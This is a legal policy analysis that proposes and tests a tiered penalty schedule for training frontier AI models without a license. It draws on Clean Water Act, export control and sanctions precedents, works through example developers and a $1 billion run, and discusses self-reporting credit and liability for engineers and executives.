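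No federal sentencing guideline exists for unlicensed training. Until the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote one, judges would look for the most similar guideline in felony cases. In misdemeanor cases they would use the general guideline, which starts at zero to six months in prison. Congress could direct the Commission to give each tier its own starting level. Otherwise, the Commission might start every tier at the same level and add points for the amount of compute, which measures the size of the run but is a very poor measure of blame.

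### Guidance or bargaining power

Defenders of tiers think they help officials match charges to blame and keep prison for the worst cases. Critics think more tiers mainly give prosecutors more bargaining power, since they can threaten a felony and settle for a misdemeanor.

The record of environmental prosecutions supports the defenders' view of who gets charged. Nearly every defendant in Uhlmann's study had done something worse than commit a technical violation, and prosecutors have used the negligence crime sparingly. But prosecutors chose those defendants mostly because of harm, deception and repeated violations, and the mental-state tiers had little effect on the choice.

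The critics' case is stronger on which tier a defendant ends up in. Cooper's charge did not match his conduct, and BP's arguably did not either. Uhlmann also found that defendants convicted at trial were more than twice as likely to go to prison as those who pleaded guilty. Prosecutors and judges may be punishing people for insisting on a trial, judges may be rewarding remorse, or the defendants with the worst facts may get the worst plea offers and so have less to lose by going to trial. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. There is little research on the decisions themselves, and *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions* (Wright, Cain and Baughman, 2025) notes that there are very few large studies of how even state and local prosecutors make them.

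The tiers seem to work better as limits on punishment than as a way to sort cases. Pleading to a negligence crime with a one-year maximum capped the punishment BP and Cooper faced, whatever they had been thinking. This is a good reason to keep the maximums modest and the gaps between them small. If the tier above a one-year misdemeanor were a willful felony with a 20-year maximum, prosecutors would have great leverage over anyone who might have known the rule.

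### When only a few companies could be charged

Defense lawyers have hundreds of Clean Water Act cases to draw on, so they can tell a client roughly what a falsified report or a nighttime discharge usually brings. Unlicensed training might produce one prosecution in several years. Lawyers would have no usual outcome to cite, and the first plea bargain would influence every later one. Researchers also couldn't repeat Uhlmann's study, because with only three defendants, a finding that all of them had behaved badly would prove almost nothing about how prosecutors use their discretion.

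Companies would also have more bargaining power than their employees. A company that can afford a frontier run can also pay for a long trial, and the agency may depend on its cooperation for safety research or on its models for government work. Prosecutors might prefer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge and drop it if the company complies with the terms for a few years. An engineer or mid-level manager has no such advantages and faces prison. The likely danger is that the company negotiates the penalty down to a fine while prosecutors press its employees to plead guilty and testify against each other.

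Favoritism would be hard to detect with so few possible defendants. An administration could prosecute one laboratory for a miscount and let a friendlier one pay a civil penalty for the same mistake, and each decision would look defensible by itself. Congress could require the agency to publish its criteria for criminal referrals before the first case, and to explain in writing each decision not to refer an unlicensed run it finds. Some details would have to stay secret to protect security or an open investigation, but a court or a congressional committee could see the full version.

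## A worked penalty schedule for one unlicensed training run

A licensing law must specify penalty amounts as well as mental states. The schedule below draws on parts of existing statutes to set penalties for unlicensed training. It is an illustration, and no legislator or organization has proposed it.

Most of the company fines are percentages of the run's computing cost, which is the chip-hours it used multiplied by a standard hourly price that the agency would publish.

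| Conduct | Mental state | Kind of penalty | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual | What the government must prove | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed training | None | Civil | 10% of computing cost | None | The training, a total above the threshold and no license | Clean Water Act, 33 U.S.C. § 1319(d) |
| Unlicensed training | Negligence, or careless disregard of whether the rule applies | Civil | 50% | $100,000 | The same, plus the lack of care that led to the violation | Banking law, 12 U.S.C. § 1818(i); nuclear enforcement policy |
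| Unlicensed training | Gross negligence or recklessness | Misdemeanor | 100% | 1 year in prison and $100,000 | The same, plus a gross deviation from reasonable care or awareness of a substantial risk | Clean Water Act, § 1319(c)(1) |
| Unlicensed training | Knowledge | Felony | 200% | 3 years and $250,000 | The defendant knew that the total was above the threshold and that there was no license | Clean Water Act, § 1319(c)(2); 18 U.S.C. § 1960 |
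| Unlicensed training | Willfulness | Felony | 300% | 6 years and $1,000,000 | The same, plus knowledge that the law required a license for the run | Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4819(b); Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. § 2272 |
| Unlicensed training after a stop order, a listed dangerous test result or the disabling of a required safeguard | Knowledge, including of the aggravating fact | Felony | 300% | 10 years and $1,000,000 | Everything in the knowing felony, plus the aggravating fact and the defendant's awareness of it | Clean Water Act, § 1319(c)(3); July FRONTIER Act, section 8(m) |
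| Running a large cluster without a working compute meter | Knowledge | Misdemeanor | $10 million | 1 year and $100,000 | The defendant knew that the meter was missing or broken | Clean Water Act, §§ 1318 and 1319(c) |
| Falsifying a compute log or tampering with a meter | Knowledge | Felony | $10 million | 2 years and $250,000 | The defendant knew of the falsehood or the tampering, whatever the true total | Clean Water Act, § 1319(c)(4) |

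For each run, a company would pay a penalty under only one of the six training tiers and would also repay whatever it gained by breaking the rule. Where the table gives a percentage, the maximum penalty would be at least $10 million, because falling chip prices would otherwise shrink the penalty for an equally dangerous run.

The prison terms for careless violations, knowing violations and false records come from the Clean Water Act. The six-year term for a willful violation is well below the 20 years in export law, for reasons explained below. The percentages are round numbers, and there is no evidence that 10% would deter a company that 5% would not.

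The agency could also ban people at fault from managing frontier training runs for up to five years. Under section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department can extend a convicted exporter's ban to anyone connected to it through ownership, control or a "position of responsibility". An AI law would need a similar rule, or a banned company could start again through a subsidiary.

### The five developers under the schedule

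At $2 per chip-hour, the invented run of 1.04 × 10^26 operations has a computing cost of $144 million. These are the maximums, before any repayment of gains:

| Developer | Tier | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Civil, no fault | $14.4 million | None |
| Careless | Misdemeanor, though some would say knowing felony | $144 million, or $288 million | 1 year, or 3 |
| Knowing | Knowing felony | $288 million | 3 years |
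| Concealing | Willful felony | $432 million | 6 years |
| Endangering | Aggravated felony, if the agency had listed the test result | $432 million | 10 years |

The careful developer stays in the lowest tier only if it also made the other checks on the agency's published list. If it skipped one, such as the calculation from the model's size and training data, the agency could reasonably call it negligent, and its maximum penalty would rise to $72 million.

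The knowing developer was unaware of the license rule, which is no defense to the lower felony but does rule out the higher one. The concealing developer knew the rule. If it had also edited its logs, prosecutors could add the false-records felony.

Managers at the endangering developer face up to ten years in prison if the agency had listed the capability their tests found. Otherwise they face three years, or six if they knew about the license rule.

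Reasonable readers could disagree about the careless developer's mental state. Suppose that in the third week an engineer offered to set up a compute counter, and the head of training replied, "Not now." That reply could come from a busy manager who never thought about the total, which is gross negligence, or from one who guessed the total and didn't want it in writing, which the law treats as knowledge.

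The first reading is better on these facts. Willful blindness requires that the manager believed the run would probably cross the threshold, and a brief refusal does not show that. If the reply had been "Not until we've finished," the second reading would be much stronger. Jurors might well split, as the participants in Ginther and colleagues' experiments did over a man who had good reason to be suspicious. A split would be less damaging because the manager knew there was no working counter and is guilty of the metering misdemeanor on either reading.

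### Whether $1 billion is a realistic cost

The invented run is just above the threshold. The largest companies train on a much bigger scale, and a fine that would hurt a small developer may mean little to them. A run costing $1 billion is a better test of whether a penalty is large enough. At the same prices and utilization, $1 billion pays for about 139,000 chips for 150 days, enough for about 7.2 × 10^26 operations.

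That cost is at the high end of published estimates. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 and still puts it in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

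A leading company could certainly afford $1 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $1 billion is about nine days of that spending.

The schedule uses a standard price instead of the company's accounts because a company fined on the basis of its own books would have every reason to record part of an illegal run as experiments. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. With a published price, the two sides would mainly argue about chip-hours, which are easier to check. Denain and Wu assume between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour, which would put the invented run's cost between $108 million and $216 million.

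### Existing penalties applied to a $1 billion run

The table applies existing penalty rules to the $1 billion run as if each rule covered unlicensed training and all 150 days counted toward the daily penalties.

| Rule | Maximum | Amount | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General federal maximum for a company's felony, with no provable gain or loss | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0.05% |
| July FRONTIER Act, no disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | $1.5 million | 0.15% |
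| Clean Water Act, civil | $68,445 a day | $10.3 million | 1% |
| California's SB 1047, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $100 million | 10% |
| S. 5616, any failure to comply | $1,000,000 a day | $150 million | 15% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $20 billion in turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover | $600 million | 60% |
| Federal alternative fine, if the gain was $400 million | Twice the gross gain or loss | $800 million | 80% |
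| July FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10,000,000 a day | $1.5 billion | 150% |
| Export controls, civil | Twice the transaction's value | $2 billion | 200% |

The highest amount is 4,000 times the lowest, partly because the rules were written for different purposes. The Clean Water Act figure, from eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*, has to suit small factories as well as oil companies.

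Daily penalties favor faster training runs. A developer that doubled its chips could finish the same run in 75 days for about the same cost, which would halve every maximum in the table that is based on a daily penalty. The richest companies can buy the most speed, so they would owe the least for each operation. The number of penalized days also depends on when the violation starts. The $1 billion run would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations on day 21, leaving 130 days of penalties if only the time above the threshold counts.

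A penalty of twice the transaction's value is hard to calculate for a company that trains on its own chips, because there is no transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security has faced this problem in export cases, and its guidelines let officials use the market value of the items or the violator's economic benefit when they cannot otherwise establish a price. For leased goods, officials generally use the value of the lease. A lease is the natural comparison for a training run, and its value gives the $2 billion in the table. An AI law should explicitly specify lease value, because the chips themselves are worth far more than five months' use of them.

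A fine set as a percentage of turnover depends on the company's revenue, whatever the run cost. For a company with $300 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is $9 billion, nine times the $1 billion cost of the run. A laboratory with wealthy investors but no revenue would face the EU's fixed alternative of €15 million, less than 2% of the run's cost.

Prosecutors relied on the federal alternative fine, in section 3571 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, for BP's $1.15 billion penalty. It applies if "any person" gained from the offense. Under that wording, a judge could base an executive's fine on the company's profit. Otherwise, the maximum fine for an individual's felony is generally $250,000.

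An unsold model is hard to value, and the two sides would probably also argue over whether "gross" gain allows any deduction for costs. The rule is still useful as a backup, and Congress would not need to act to keep it, because section 3571 applies unless a statute specifically exempts an offense from it.

### A maximum so low that it works as a fee

At $10,000 a day, a company would pay $1.5 million in fines for a $1 billion training run, which it could budget for as an ordinary operating expense. Anthropic spent $1.5 million on computing about every twenty minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

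The penalty is better compared with the cost of waiting for a license than with the cost of the run. The $1 billion run uses about $6.7 million of computing a day. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, each day of waiting wastes that amount, so paying even $1 million a day to start early would be much cheaper. Most companies would find other work for the chips in the meantime, which lowers the cost of waiting, but they would still lose time to competitors.

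By this measure, the penalty in the schedule's lowest tier is too low. Ten percent of the cost is $100 million, which a company would lose in only 15 idle days. A company that expected a six-month review might gladly pay that instead if the agency could not prove fault. Making the company repay its gains should close much of that gap, but the value of a head start is hard to calculate.

The adjustment is to ensure that paying the penalty does not give the developer the right to use the model. The developer could not use, sell or further train an unlicensed model until the agency had reviewed it, and would have to keep it secure in the meantime. Courts can already do something similar in pollution cases, where 33 U.S.C. § 1319 lets EPA seek a temporary or permanent injunction as well as a penalty. A hold would remove most of the advantage for a company that trained early to beat a competitor,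 but would be a small burden on the careful developer if its model was safe and the agency worked quickly.

### A gap so large that it rewards ignorance

If a law punished careless training with a fine and willful training with 20 years in prison, with nothing in between, a head of training who meant to finish the run anyway would be much safer not knowing the counting rules. Reading one memo about those rules from the legal department could expose that person to the prison term, when otherwise the company would only have been fined.

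The schedule's prison terms rise in smaller steps, from none to one year, then three, six and ten. Learning about the license rule raises the maximum by three years, which still gives people some reason to stay ignorant, as any scheme based on knowledge does. The smaller steps weaken that incentive, and the metering offense makes one common kind of ignorance a crime.

The rest of the adjustment is to give people who discover a violation a way out. A developer would earn credit by doing four things:

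- stop the run within 24 hours of having facts from which a reasonable engineer would conclude that it had crossed the threshold;
- secure the model;
- report the violation within 72 hours, before the agency asks about it;
- apply for a license.

The clock starts with the facts, as it does for incident reports under the July FRONTIER Act.

A blameless developer that did all four would owe only its gain. A negligent or grossly negligent one would have its maximum fine halved, and prosecutors could not charge the misdemeanor. Reckless, knowing and willful violators would also get the lower maximum, but they could still be prosecuted. If they were protected from prosecution, a company could cross the threshold on purpose, planning to report itself the next day and escape charges. Putting these terms in the statute would bind the Justice Department, which a promise from the agency could not do.

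The halving comes from export and sanctions enforcement. BIS's starting penalties are half as large for companies that report themselves. The Treasury's sanctions office also cuts its base penalty for an egregious violation from the full statutory maximum to half of it when a company self-reports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and sanctions penalties increased*.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter penalized for shipments to restricted Chinese entity* describes a closer parallel to the careful developer. An exporter's screening system missed a restricted company because of a data-entry error, and the exporter shipped goods to it without a license. BIS still imposed a penalty, but an official said the exporter's voluntary disclosure and "extensive cooperation" had reduced it significantly.

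Now suppose the careful developer discovers its software fault on day 146 of the invented run, a day after crossing the threshold. It has three main choices:

| What it does | Maximum for the company, besides repaying its gain | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and completes the other steps | Nothing | None |
| Stops but tells nobody | $14.4 million | None |
| Trains until day 150 | $432 million | 6 years in prison |

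The third choice is a willful felony, because a developer that checked its forecast against the threshold knew about the license rule. It would be foolish to continue for four more days, which would use about $3.8 million of computing, when the developer can save the model and finish the run later if it gets a license.

The second choice is harder to discourage. A developer that thinks it is unlikely to be caught may keep quiet, particularly if it expects the agency to hold its model for months. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is at most $1.44 million. A separate penalty for failing to report a known violation would help, as would fast reviews for developers that come forward.

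### A felony that falls on junior engineers

The engineers who watch the logs are most likely to know a run's total compute, and the executive who sets the deadline may never see it. A felony for anyone who "knowingly" trains without a license could therefore apply more easily to the engineer than to the executive.

In the case of a knowing developer, an engineer sees the run's total compute pass 10^26 operations on day 145 and tells the head of training, who replies that the run must finish by Friday. Both know the total and know there is no license. If the engineer carries on as instructed, both have arguably committed the same felony, though only the head of training could have stopped the run without losing their job.

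General sentencing law could make matters worse. When a court sets a company's fine, Section 3572 of Title 18 requires it to consider any steps the company took to discipline the employees responsible. That is sensible when the company disciplines the right people, but it also gives executives a reason to fire an engineer before sentencing.

The adjustment limits individual liability for the training felonies to people who had the authority to stop the run and who ordered, permitted or approved it. "Permitted" and "approved" come from the export statute, which forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited act. The authority requirement is adapted from the Clean Water Act's clause on responsible corporate officers, although that clause adds executives as possible defendants without removing anyone. An AI law would have to state that an engineer who reported the total to a superior and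 then followed instructions was not guilty of aiding the crime. The exemption would not cover engineers who falsified a log or hid the total from their managers.

Executives might respond by making sure nobody tells them anything. The law could require companies to send monthly compute totals to a named executive with the power to stop the run, and the agency could send its own warnings to the same person. When EPA issues a compliance order against a corporation, it already has to serve a copy on the appropriate corporate officers. An executive who ignored these messages would be at least grossly negligent. If prosecutors could show that the executive had read them, the messages would also be good evidence of knowledge.

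The schedule also needs to prevent companies from paying fines imposed on individuals. Section 3572 bars a company from paying a criminal fine imposed on a director, officer or employee, directly or indirectly, unless the court finds that state law expressly permits it. That rule covers only criminal sentences, so the schedule's $100,000 civil fine for negligent managers would need a similar clause to stop the company from reimbursing them.
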